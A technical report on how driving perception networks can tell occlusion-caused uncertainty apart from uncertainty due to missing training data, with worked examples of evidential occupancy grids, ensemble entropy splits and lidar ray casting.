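# Telling occlusion apart from missing training data in the uncertainty of driving perception networks

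## Two reasons why a place on the map is unknown

An automated vehicle plans its movements on a map of the space around it. Software recomputes this map several times a second from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and a neural network now often does most of the computation. The map marks each place as free, occupied or unknown, and the way to fix an unknown place depends on why it is unknown.

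A van parked on a narrow street blocks the sensors' view of a strip of road behind it, where a pedestrian may be standing. The network's training data contained thousands of parked vans, but the sensors have no measurement from that strip. Further along, a carnival float carrying a plaster dragon stands in the lane, in full view of every sensor. The training data contained no carnival floats, so the network's output for that spot may be very unreliable. If the vehicle moves forward two metres, the strip behind the van comes into view, but the float is still a kind of object missing from the training data.

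### From sensor data to an occupancy grid

The map is usually an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and records whether each is free, occupied or unknown. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, trace the idea to work by Elfes in 1989, in which every cell holds one number, the probability that something occupies it. Van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues (2021), in *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping*, use square cells 16 centimetres wide, about 180,000 of which cover an area of 82 by 56 metres. Some grids are three-dimensional, and their cells are called voxels.

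A vehicle could instead keep a list of detected objects. But detectors often find only the classes of object in their training data, as van Kempen and colleagues point out, and the world holds far more kinds of object than any data set. A grid only has to show whether each cell is occupied, so it handles unfamiliar objects such as a carnival float better, though it can still get them wrong.

No sensor measures occupancy directly. A lidar measures how long a pulse takes to return, which is about 67 nanoseconds for a wall ten metres away. An inverse sensor model works backwards from this measurement to the likely state of each cell in the map. The geometric version for lidar is simple. It assigns a high probability of being free to the cells the pulse passed through, and a high probability of being occupied to the cell where the echo arose. The measurement gives no information about the cells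 beyond that one, so they keep their initial probabilities.

Such rules have to assume where the ground is, and they fail on uneven terrain and in moving traffic. Researchers therefore train networks as inverse sensor models. *Probably Unknown* (Weston, Cen and colleagues, 2018) does this for radar, whose raw returns are hard to interpret. Unlike the pulse-by-pulse rule, a network can use the whole scene, so it can infer a parked car's bonnet from the rear of the car, even though no pulse reached the bonnet.

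The drawback of learning is that the network's output for the dragon depends on the examples it learned from, and none of them resembled a dragon. The geometric rule has no training set, so it treats the dragon like any other cluster of echoes. Occlusion affects every inverse sensor model, while a shortage of training data affects only the learned ones.

### What a probability of 0.5 leaves out

Grid software usually stores the probability p that a cell is occupied as its log-odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), because it can then combine measurements by adding them. With no prior knowledge, a cell starts at L = 0, which corresponds to p = 0.5. Each measurement that points to an obstacle adds a fixed amount to L, and each measurement that points to free space subtracts a fixed amount. The cell behind the van has had no measurements, so its L is still 0. A cell at the ragged edge of a hedge has had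 ten measurements for occupied and ten of equal strength for free, so its L is also 0. Both cells therefore have p = 0.5, even though the van cell has no evidence and the hedge cell has plenty of conflicting evidence.

This weakness is one reason why van Kempen and colleagues stopped using a single probability. *Reducing Uncertainty by Fusing Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2020) describes the same problem, which also arises outside mapping. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known. Averaging over all the biases the unknown coin might have also gives a probability of one half for heads. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) go further in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* and argue that no single probability distribution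 can fully express ignorance.

A common remedy comes from the evidence theory of Dempster and Shafer. Each cell holds three belief masses that sum to one: a mass for free, a mass for occupied, and an unknown mass for the evidence that is missing. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence e, zero or more, for each of the two states, and the masses follow by division:

belief in free = e(free) / S

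belief in occupied = e(occupied) / S

unknown mass = K / S, where S = K + e(free) + e(occupied)

K is the number of states, here 2. With no evidence, S equals K and the unknown mass is 1. As evidence grows, S grows and the unknown mass shrinks towards zero.

If the network outputs 9 units of evidence for free and 9 for occupied at the hedge, then S = 2 + 18 = 20, both beliefs are 9/20 = 0.45, and the unknown mass is 2/20 = 0.1. Behind the van, a well-trained network outputs no evidence, so S = 2, both beliefs are 0, and the unknown mass is 1. To get a single probability back, Berlenko and Krinkin add half of the unknown mass to the belief in occupied. This gives 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 for the hedge and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the space behind the van. The old probability is still available, but the cells can now be distinguished by their unknown mass, and the hedge can be identified as a conflict, with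 strong evidence for both free and occupied. The same arithmetic works in three dimensions, and *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) assigns such masses to voxels.

Berlenko and Krinkin also describe a grid that keeps this distinction without belief masses. It stores the number of measurements next to the log-odds, so L = 0 after twenty measurements can be told apart from L = 0 after none. This may be enough for a grid that adds up lidar echoes by a fixed rule.

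The unknown mass does not indicate why evidence is missing. A network could output little evidence for the strip behind the van because no pulse reached it, and little evidence for the dragon because its shape matched nothing in training. Both would look the same on the map. The network may not even output little evidence for the dragon, because it learns to predict the evidence rather than counting measurements, and the prediction can be wrongly high for an unfamiliar object. Manchingal and colleagues add that with many of the loss functions used to train such networks, the uncertainty that should fall as training data accumulate does not.

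### Defining each uncertainty by its remedy

It is therefore safer to define the two uncertainties by what would remove them than by the numbers a particular network assigns them.

Occlusion uncertainty arises when something blocks the view of a cell, and it remains however much training data the network has had. A new viewpoint or another sensor can remove it. The vehicle can get a new viewpoint by moving. In *Evidential Occupancy Grid Map Augmentation using Deep Learning*, Wirges, Stiller and Hartenbach (2018) observe that single scans are sparse and full of occlusions, and they build their reference maps from many scans taken at different positions. Other vehicles can also provide viewpoints. In the 2020 work on fusing grids, a cloud service combines the maps of several vehicles to fill in cells for which one of them lacks evidence. Radar can help too, because it sometimes returns echoes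 from beyond the first object in its path, where lidar gets nothing.

Model ignorance is uncertainty caused by having too few similar cases in the training data, and more such data would reduce it. To remove it for the dragon, someone has to record carnival floats, label the recordings and retrain the network. This can only help at future carnivals, not the vehicle now in the street.

Training data reduce the uncertainty about hidden cells, but only up to a point. Suppose the recordings include a vast number of streets that produce exactly the same sensor data as this one, and somebody stands behind the van in 2 percent of them. A network with no relevant training has no grounds for any answer, so 0.5 is as good as another. A well-trained network gives 0.02. The difference between the two answers is due to model ignorance, which the recordings removed. Further recordings cannot move the answer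 from 0.02 to 0 or 1, because the streets produce the same sensor data with or without a pedestrian. The remaining uncertainty is occlusion uncertainty, and a view from the other side of the van would remove it. *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which predicts voxels from camera images, similarly argues that the ambiguity lies in the available observations and that optimising the model does not necessarily eliminate it.

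The word "such" matters in the definition of model ignorance because more data from the same source can fail to reduce uncertainty at all, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's example, all training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the label in an unvisited region equals a hidden bit that affects no other data. No amount of data from the visited region reduces the uncertainty about the unvisited one, but a single observation from the unvisited region removes all of it. Young also considers a less extreme case, in which a small share η of the training samples comes from the region that matters. There, n samples barely reduce the uncertainty until n is at least of the order of 1/η. If a fleet meets a carnival float once in a million recorded scenes, its operator needs roughly a million more scenes of ordinary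 driving to noticeably reduce the uncertainty about floats, so it is cheaper to send one car to a carnival.

Whether a cell is hidden and whether its surroundings are familiar are separate questions, so all four combinations occur.

| | Familiar: many similar cases in training | Unfamiliar: few or no similar cases in training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The near side of the parked van. Little uncertainty of either kind. | The dragon on its trailer. Model ignorance, which recordings of similar objects would reduce. |
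| Hidden | The road behind the van. Occlusion uncertainty, which a new viewpoint would remove. | The road behind the dragon. Both kinds, and neither remedy is enough alone. |

The road behind the dragon float may be unknown for both reasons. Moving the vehicle brings the road into view, but whatever appears there, perhaps a row of dancers in costume, may be as unfamiliar as the float. Visible but unfamiliar scenes also matter in practice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the first death of a driver in a self-driving car, which happened after 130 million miles of testing. The researchers they cite attribute it to extremely rare circumstances.

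### Why researchers disagree about "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Most of the literature calls uncertainty aleatoric ("relating to chance") if more training data cannot remove it, and epistemic ("relating to knowledge") if more data can. There is little disagreement about the dragon, which is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the training data did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *OCCUQ* (2025), a study of occupancy prediction from camera images, both treat epistemic uncertainty as the quantity for detecting such inputs.

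Papers differ on how to classify the uncertainty in the strip behind the van. Weston and colleagues call it aleatoric because it is inherent in how a radar scan is formed. Duan and colleagues do the same for camera images and explicitly distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty. Yet van Kempen and colleagues colour cells without evidence black, their colour for maximum epistemic uncertainty. *Representing the Unknown* (2018), a study of decision making in automated driving, also discusses drivable but occluded space as epistemic uncertainty. *Combined Registration and Fusion of Evidential Occupancy Grid Maps* (2023) equates aleatoric uncertainty with conflicting data and epistemic uncertainty with missing data, which makes the uncertainty at the hedge aleatoric and that behind the van epistemic. There is a good argument for this usage, because whether somebody is standing behind the van is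 not random, and the vehicle merely lacks the information.

An engineer who reads "high epistemic uncertainty" in a paper on occupancy grids cannot tell whether the remedy is more training data or a different view of the street.

The theoretical literature explains how both usages can be correct. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for structural engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By this definition, the uncertainty about what is behind the van is aleatory for someone who can only retrain the network, but epistemic for someone who can move the vehicle. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same point with two classes that overlap when plotted along a single feature, so that even a perfect model can only give probabilities in the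 overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes, which shows that the uncertainty was aleatoric only relative to the original description of the problem. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise counts measuring additional features as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) extends the argument from the choice of features to the choice of model class.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue more strictly that the reducible part of an uncertainty has no definite size until one specifies how errors are scored, how the model learns, and the policy for acquiring new data. They also think the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have been used for too many different quantities. Young likewise treats reducibility as a property of an uncertainty paired with a way of acquiring data.

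For the van, the bookkeeping fits on one line. Write x for the current scan, D for the training data, z for a scan from a second viewpoint, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for even odds and 0 for certainty. Let H(cell | x) stand for the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited relevant training data. Then

H(cell | x, D) = [H(cell | x, D) − H(cell | x)] + [H(cell | x) − H(cell | x, z)] + H(cell | x, z)

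The bracket containing D is model ignorance, and the one containing z is occlusion uncertainty. The term outside the brackets is the uncertainty that remains after both remedies, such as sensor noise. In the pedestrian example, the total starts at 1 bit for a prediction of 0.5, falls to 0.14 bits for a prediction of 0.02, and reaches 0 once a clear second view is available, so model ignorance accounts for 0.86 bits and occlusion uncertainty for 0.14. Weston and colleagues in effect hold x fixed, so they count everything outside the D bracket as aleatoric. Those who call hidden cells epistemic are referring to uncertainty about z. Both sides accept the same terms in the sum but disagree about which to call epistemic.

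The parts of the sum are hard to measure because nobody has unlimited training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that standard estimates of what such data would achieve can be far off, even for very simple models.

The label can also change as the vehicle approaches the van. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* discusses a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. One can call its uncertainty epistemic while it can still ask questions and aleatoric once it has to answer, an argument that goes back to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. One can likewise call the vehicle's uncertainty epistemic while it can still edge forward for a better view, and aleatoric once it has to commit to passing.

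Changing what the vehicle can measure affects both kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra input features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Suppose an engineer adds a second lidar at the front corner of the car, where it can detect objects behind the van sooner. This reduces the uncertainty from occlusion, but the network has not been trained on data from two lidars. Until the engineer has recorded enough driving with the new layout, epistemic uncertainty may rise even in cells that the old network handled well.

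## How the two uncertainties differ in a network's output

Engineers cannot measure model ignorance directly, so they commonly estimate it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The members usually share an architecture and a set of recordings, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the recordings determine the answer for a cell, these differences should hardly matter and the members should agree. Otherwise, the members extrapolate differently and their outputs spread out.

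### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Suppose the ensemble has M networks, and network m outputs p_m, the probability that something occupies a certain cell. The map stores the average of these outputs, p̄. The entropy of a cell with two states is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. Even odds give ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The entropy of the averaged prediction, h(p̄), is called the predictive entropy and includes uncertainty from all causes.

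To split it, imagine drawing one network at random and then drawing the state of the cell from that network's prediction. An observer who does not know which network came up faces an uncertainty of h(p̄). An observer who does know faces h(p_m), which averages (1/M) Σ h(p_m) over all the networks. The difference is the mutual information I between the choice of network and the state of the cell, so

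h(p̄) = (1/M) Σ h(p_m) + I

Because p̄ is the average of the p_m, subtracting the average entropy from h(p̄) leaves

I = (1/M) Σ [ p_m ln(p_m / p̄) + (1 − p_m) ln((1 − p_m) / (1 − p̄)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one network's prediction is from the average prediction. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore zero only if all the networks output the same probability.

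*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018, and Smith and Gal with popularising it the same year. Under the usual reading, the average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. On a map, occlusion uncertainty and sensor noise should then appear in the average entropy, and uncertainty from missing training data in the mutual information.

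Take two cells on the street from the previous section. One lies in a parking bay hidden behind the van. The training data contained a great many such bays, and half of them held a car. The other cell is where the plaster dragon stands, in full view but unlike anything in the training data. Five networks might give these outputs:

| | Hidden parking bay | Visible dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the five networks | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.90, 0.10, 0.50 |
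| Averaged prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.693 nats | 0.348 nats |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.345 nats |

For the dragon, the five entropies are 0.199, 0.199, 0.325, 0.325 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.348. The remaining 0.345 nats are the mutual information, which comes from disagreement among the networks. Four of the networks make fairly confident predictions, but two predict that the cell is occupied and two that it is free. The network that outputs 0.50 adds nothing to the mutual information, because its prediction equals the average.

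A map that stores only the averaged prediction would show the same value for both cells. Adding the mutual information, which is one more number per cell, is enough to tell them apart in this example.

### What more training data change

The two parts should also respond differently to more training data, which is easiest to see without a neural network. Suppose that on quieter streets a fifth of the parking bays behind vans hold a car, and an engineer estimates this share by counting. Before counting, the engineer treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If k of the n bays counted hold a car, the estimate is p = (k + 1)/(n + 2), and its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/(n + 3). The entropy split also applies here if each possible share is treated as a member of an infinitely large ensemble, weighted by how plausible it is after the count.

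| Occupied bays counted | Estimate | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted yet | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.562 | 0.523 | 0.039 |
| 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |

With 10,000 bays, the engineer knows the share almost exactly, and the mutual information is almost zero. The average entropy is still 0.500 nats, because the engineer knows that a fifth of such bays hold a car but not whether this one does.

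The top row also shows a weakness of mutual information. An engineer who has counted nothing knows nothing about the share, yet the mutual information is only 0.193 nats, well below the 0.345 nats for the dragon. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists as a known fault that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. It is highest when confident predictions disagree, so a threshold for "unfamiliar" has to come from test data rather than from the theoretical maximum.

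Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, tested the same prediction on real networks. Instead of an ensemble they used dropout sampling, which runs one network many times, switches off a random selection of its units on each run, and treats the runs like the members of an ensemble. For the aleatoric part they gave the network an extra output, a variance σ² that estimates how large its own error will be. Training minimises

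(error)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger σ² shrinks the first term of the loss but increases the second. For a single example, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar examples σ² approaches their average squared error. Nobody has to label the uncertainty by hand. This report calls σ² the learned noise.

Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate the distance to every pixel in a photograph, using a quarter, a half and all of the 400 training images in Make3D, a data set of photographs with laser-measured distances. Consistent with the theory, the variance from dropout sampling fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78 as the training data grew, while the learned noise stayed nearly constant at 0.506, 0.521 and 0.485. When they tested the network trained on all 400 images on indoor photographs from another data set, the dropout variance rose to 4.87 and the learned noise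 was 0.461, which also fits the theory.

In their results for labelling objects in street scenes, the entropy they report as aleatoric was higher on indoor scenes (0.264) than on street scenes (0.111), although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar inputs. The dropout variance on indoor scenes was also slightly higher after training on all the street images (0.0118) than after training on a quarter of them (0.0109). Young argues that new data must come from the region that matters, so one would not expect more street images to reduce the network's uncertainty about indoor scenes.

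Researchers can run a more controlled experiment when they know the exact probabilities behind their data. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses such data to train image classifiers. The aleatoric part of their error stayed at about 0.10 nats regardless of training set size, while the epistemic part fell as a power law in that size and kept falling after the total error had levelled off. An engineer who watches only the total error could therefore stop collecting data while the network is still learning.

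In the parking-bay count, the variance of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, point out that this rate holds for models whose parameters the data can determine. Large neural networks have far more parameters than the data can determine, so many different settings fit the training data equally well. In vision and language tasks, their uncertainty still fell along predictable curves as the training data grew, but even large data sets typically did not make the epistemic part negligible.

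### An early test with lidar

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) were among the first to compare the two measures in a driving system. They trained a network to detect vehicles on 9,918 lidar frames from 29 drives in KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and tested it on 2,010 frames from six others. The network drew a three-dimensional box around each vehicle instead of filling in a grid, but the far corners of a box raise the same problem as hidden cells, because no lidar pulse reaches them.

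To measure epistemic uncertainty, the researchers ran the network 40 times per frame with half of the units in its last hidden layers switched off at random, and measured how much the predicted boxes varied. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, they trained the network to estimate the noise in each corner coordinate of a box. The noise estimate had a correlation of 0.537 with the distance to the vehicle, while the variation between runs had a correlation of −0.029. Uncertainty that comes from the sensor is expected to rise with distance, because a distant car returns few lidar points however many cars are in the training data.

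Occluded corners had higher learned noise than corners facing the lidar. The dropout measure was often high for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training data, and for "ghost" detections where there was no vehicle. The dropout measure was lower for boxes that closely matched the true vehicle, while the learned noise had little relation to accuracy.

The evidence on occlusion is thin. Feng and colleagues show the difference between near and far corners in two example scenes and give no statistics for the whole test set. Their main numbers concern distance, which reduces the number of lidar points, as occlusion does, but does not block the view. They used one data set and one class of object, and they modeled learned noise only for the position of the boxes, not for the classification of objects.

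*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) used KITTI's occlusion labels, which grade each car as fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded. For a camera-based detector, the learned noise of the box had a correlation of 0.485 with occlusion and 0.090 with distance. For a lidar-based detector the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.126 for occlusion and 0.551 for distance. The paper attributes this to viewpoint, because cars overlap in a camera image but not in lidar data seen from above.

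A correlation of 0.126 is weak support for using learned noise as an indicator of occlusion in lidar maps. It does not contradict the earlier example scenes, because the 2020 figure is based on noise summed over the whole box, and a few uncertain far corners may have little effect on the total. A grid has an advantage here because it keeps a separate value for every cell.

### Learned noise also reflects missing data

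The formula for training σ² depends on the size of the error but not on its cause. If a network makes large errors on some inputs because it saw few like them in training, σ² can rise for those inputs too.

Most cars in KITTI point in one of four directions, at right angles to each other. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection*, found that the average learned noise for a car's heading rose almost in a straight line with the angle to the nearest of these directions (correlation 0.99). The lidar measures a diagonal car almost as well as one aligned with these directions, so the likely cause, which they also suggest, is that the network had too few diagonal cars to learn from. Learned noise was also higher for the cars that KITTI grades as hard, which are more occluded, more distant or cut off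 by the edge of the image. A high value could therefore mean a blocked view or an unusual heading.

Wirges, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps*, found that the two uncertainties overlapped. Their detector takes a grid map as input and also uses KITTI. Its dropout measure did depend on distance. It was very high close to the sensor, fell steeply up to about 20 metres and rose again beyond 40 metres, roughly following the number of training examples at each distance. The learned noise was also high close to the sensor, even though lidar measures well there, and Wirges and colleagues attribute this to the small number of nearby examples as well.

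This result also suggests a different reading of the correlation of −0.029 in the first lidar study. The correlation coefficient only detects straight-line relationships. A measure that is high near the sensor, low in the middle and high again far away depends strongly on distance, but its correlation with distance can be close to zero. The 2018 study does not give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

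Kendall and Gal trained one network with only learned noise and another with only dropout sampling, and found that the two measures ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way. They concluded that when a model estimates only one uncertainty, that estimate compensates for the missing one. An engineer who wants to separate the two uncertainties should therefore estimate both, and should not treat a learned-noise output alone as a sign of occlusion.

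Estimating both uncertainties takes extra computing time. The 2018 detector processed only 0.3 frames per second with dropout sampling. In the 2020 comparison, Feng and colleagues also trained camera detectors on 70,000 frames and found that ensembles of five networks predicted uncertainty hardly better than a single network. They suggest that training on so much data had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty, and conclude that the improvement did not justify the extra computation.

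That conclusion conflicts with Rosso and colleagues' finding that large data sets do not make epistemic uncertainty negligible, partly because the two studies measured different things. The scores in the 2020 comparison measure the quality of the combined prediction, averaged over many ordinary objects. They do not show whether disagreement between the networks would identify a rare object, such as one carnival float in a million frames, which is the reason for using an ensemble in a vehicle. A later section compares methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single run of one network.

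### When the split gives the wrong answer

Networks with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistake. Suppose the dragon has a flat grey tail that lies across the lane, and flat grey surfaces in the training data were nearly always road. All five networks might then output 0.02 for the cells under the tail. The mutual information would be 0 and the predictive entropy 0.098 nats, exactly as for empty road in full view, so the error can't be detected from the split.

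The networks might also all output 0.50 for the dragon, the same as for the hidden parking bay. The vehicle might then edge forward for a better view of an object it can already see clearly.

Young shows that training can produce this second pattern. The experiment uses the two regions from the previous section, but the label in the unvisited region now matches the hidden bit only 90 percent of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty there is 0.368 nats, however much data the networks get from the visited region. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. All eight networks had learned to predict 0.50, the best available answer, so they agreed with each other even though the true epistemic uncertainty had not changed.

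Young's proof of this collapse applies when training has a single best solution that every member finds. An ensemble trained once on a fixed set of driving recordings is closer to a second case, where many solutions fit the data equally well. For linear models in this second case, Young proves that the variance between members grows with the square of the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the apparent ignorance, although the data are the same. Real networks lie somewhere between the two cases. This makes the absolute size of the disagreement hard to interpret, and a threshold set for one ensemble may not suit another with different training settings.

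An ensemble may miss more or less of its own ignorance depending on the size of its networks. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) splits the epistemic part of the error into a share that disagreement between the networks reveals and a share that it does not. The revealed share generally grew with model size in all five families of language models studied. This is encouraging for ensembles of large networks, but the study did not include perception networks, and a vehicle's networks must be small enough to run several times a second on limited hardware.

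The split is also hard to interpret when an unfamiliar object blocks the view. For a cell behind the dragon, the five networks might output 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is again 0.5, the mutual information is about 0.10 nats and the average entropy is about 0.59 nats. These networks have not learned about carnivals, so their average entropy is no basis for estimating how much occlusion uncertainty would remain once they had. If dancers almost always walk directly behind a float, well-trained networks would output a probability close to 1, and very little uncertainty would remain even though the cell is hidden.

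The top row of the parking-bay count has the same problem. Before the engineer has counted any bays, the average entropy is 0.500 nats, which comes entirely from the assumption that every share of occupied bays is equally likely. If only 2 percent of the bays were occupied, unlimited counting would leave 0.098 nats of uncertainty. The average entropy estimates occlusion uncertainty well only where the networks have little left to learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, adds that the standard reading assumes the chosen type of model can represent the true process. If it cannot, all the networks may agree on the same distorted answer, and neither part of the split accounts for the distortion.

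Some occlusions are rare even though the objects involved are familiar. A lorry jackknifed across a junction can hide an entire street. The training data may contain thousands of lorries but none in this position, so the networks' predictions may differ widely for the cells behind it. The high mutual information would then suggest a need for more training data, but the vehicle would still need another viewpoint to detect what is in the street now.

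In both of these cases, the cell is hidden and the networks have not learned what to predict for it. We can tell that the cell is hidden from the positions of the sensor, the obstacle and the cell, but not from the entropy split.

### A total reported as one of its parts

Even where the networks behave as the theory expects, a wrong formula can fail to separate the two uncertainties. *Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) presents a system in which several vehicles share camera data by radio and a network combines the data into a map seen from above. A second network generates a range of plausible weights for the last part of the first network, rather than one fixed set. The researchers draw ten sets of weights from this range, and the ten resulting maps serve the same purpose as the outputs of ten ensemble members.

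Jagtap and colleagues use the variance between the ten predictions as epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable. For aleatoric uncertainty, they use the entropy of the averaged prediction, h(p̄), but this is the total uncertainty, which includes the disagreement between the predictions. The aleatoric part would be the average of the ten separate entropies.

The two cells from the start of this section show the effect. For the hidden parking bay, the formulas from *Hyper-V2X* correctly give an epistemic uncertainty of 0 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.693 nats, the highest possible value. For the visible dragon, they give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.145, measured as a variance, and the same aleatoric uncertainty, although the correct aleatoric value is 0.348 nats. Someone who uses the aleatoric map to find hidden areas would therefore mistake the dragon for one.

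Both of the paper's uncertainty maps are high at the edges of vehicles, and both rise when the researchers compress the shared data more heavily. The maps do not show whether compression increased both kinds of uncertainty or only one, because the total can rise when the predictions disagree more, even if their average entropy stays the same. Jagtap and colleagues nevertheless take the pattern as a sign that the estimates are reliable. The paper's accuracy and calibration scores do not reveal the problem, because they depend only on the averaged prediction. Correcting it takes little extra computation, since the system already computes the ten predictions needed.

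Other studies make the opposite mistake and treat the same quantity, the entropy of the averaged prediction, as epistemic uncertainty. The first lidar study by Feng and colleagues lists it as an epistemic measure next to mutual information, and Wirges and colleagues use it as their only epistemic measure for an object's class. By that measure, the hidden parking bay has the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, although the five networks agree completely and more data would not help.

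Researchers who prefer variances can use a split that works the same way. For a cell with two states it is

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the variance between the networks. For the dragon this gives 0.25 = 0.105 + 0.145, and for the parking bay 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. Variances and entropies have different scales, so a variance from this formula can't be added to an entropy from the other one.

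An engineer can check any implementation by entering the five outputs for each cell. For the dragon, the aleatoric value should be 0.348 nats, or 0.105 as a variance. For the parking bay, the epistemic value should be 0 in both versions.

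## Marking which cells the sensors could see

Software can work out which cells are hidden by tracing the path of each lidar pulse through the grid. This method needs no training data, so it works as well for the plaster dragon as for the parked van.

### Following one ray

Suppose a pulse from the lidar on the car's roof hits the side of the van and returns after 43 nanoseconds, which puts the van about 6.4 metres away. With cells one metre wide, the first ten cells along the ray come out as follows:

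| Cells | Distance from the sensor | What happened to the pulse | Visibility | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 to 6 m | It passed through | Seen | Free |
| 7 | 6 to 7 m | It bounced back | Seen | Occupied |
| 8 to 10 | 7 to 10 m | It never arrived | Hidden | Unknown |

The van is two metres wide, so cell 8 contains its far half, and cells 9 and 10 contain the road behind it. Ray casting marks all three cells the same way.

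Engineers call this procedure ray casting. Most rays cross the grid at an angle, so the software has to find every cell on the path. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Occ3D*, a set of occupancy labels for two public driving data sets. They compute how far along the ray the next cell boundary lies in each of the three directions, step across the nearest boundary, update that distance and repeat. A graphics processor does this for up to two million lidar points in about 10 milliseconds.

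Some cells have no measurement even though nothing blocks the view. At 40 metres, two lidar beams one degree apart are separated by 70 centimetres, so a 20-centimetre cell can lie between them. Tian and colleagues count a voxel as observed only if a pulse passed through it or bounced off it, and label all others "unobserved". That label therefore covers cells between beams as well as hidden cells.

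*Humanoid-OmniOcc* (2026), a data set for robots, uses a different rule. It draws a line from the sensor to every voxel in the field of view and marks the voxel as unknown if an occupied voxel lies in between, and as free otherwise. This fills the gaps between beams, but it treats a missing echo as evidence of free space. If the van were matt black and returned no echo, the first rule would leave all ten cells unobserved, since there would be no lidar point to draw a ray to. The second would mark all ten as free, including the two that contain the van, because no occupied voxel would block the lines to them.

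### Where the simple rule fails

A map seen from above ignores the height of a pulse. Let the lidar be H = 2 metres above the road, and let a wall of height h = 1 metre stand at a distance of d = 5 metres. A pulse aimed at the road 20 metres ahead is still 1.5 metres up when it crosses the wall. On a flat grid this pulse marks the wall's cell as free, while a lower pulse hits the wall and marks the same cell as occupied. The wall hides the road only up to a distance of

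d · H / (H − h) = 5 · 2 / (2 − 1) = 10 metres

If the software marks everything behind the first return as hidden, it also discards the road beyond 10 metres, which the lidar can measure. The van is taller than the sensor, so it hides the road behind it at any distance.

Voxels avoid this problem, but making a flat map still requires combining each column of voxels into one cell. In their 2018 work on reference maps, Wirges and colleagues do this for the layer between 0.2 and 3 metres above the ground by multiplying the free beliefs of all the voxels in a column. Ten voxels with a free belief of 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A single voxel that no pulse reached has a free belief of 0, which makes the whole product 0. A column can therefore be mostly unknown even though pulses crossed nearly all of it.

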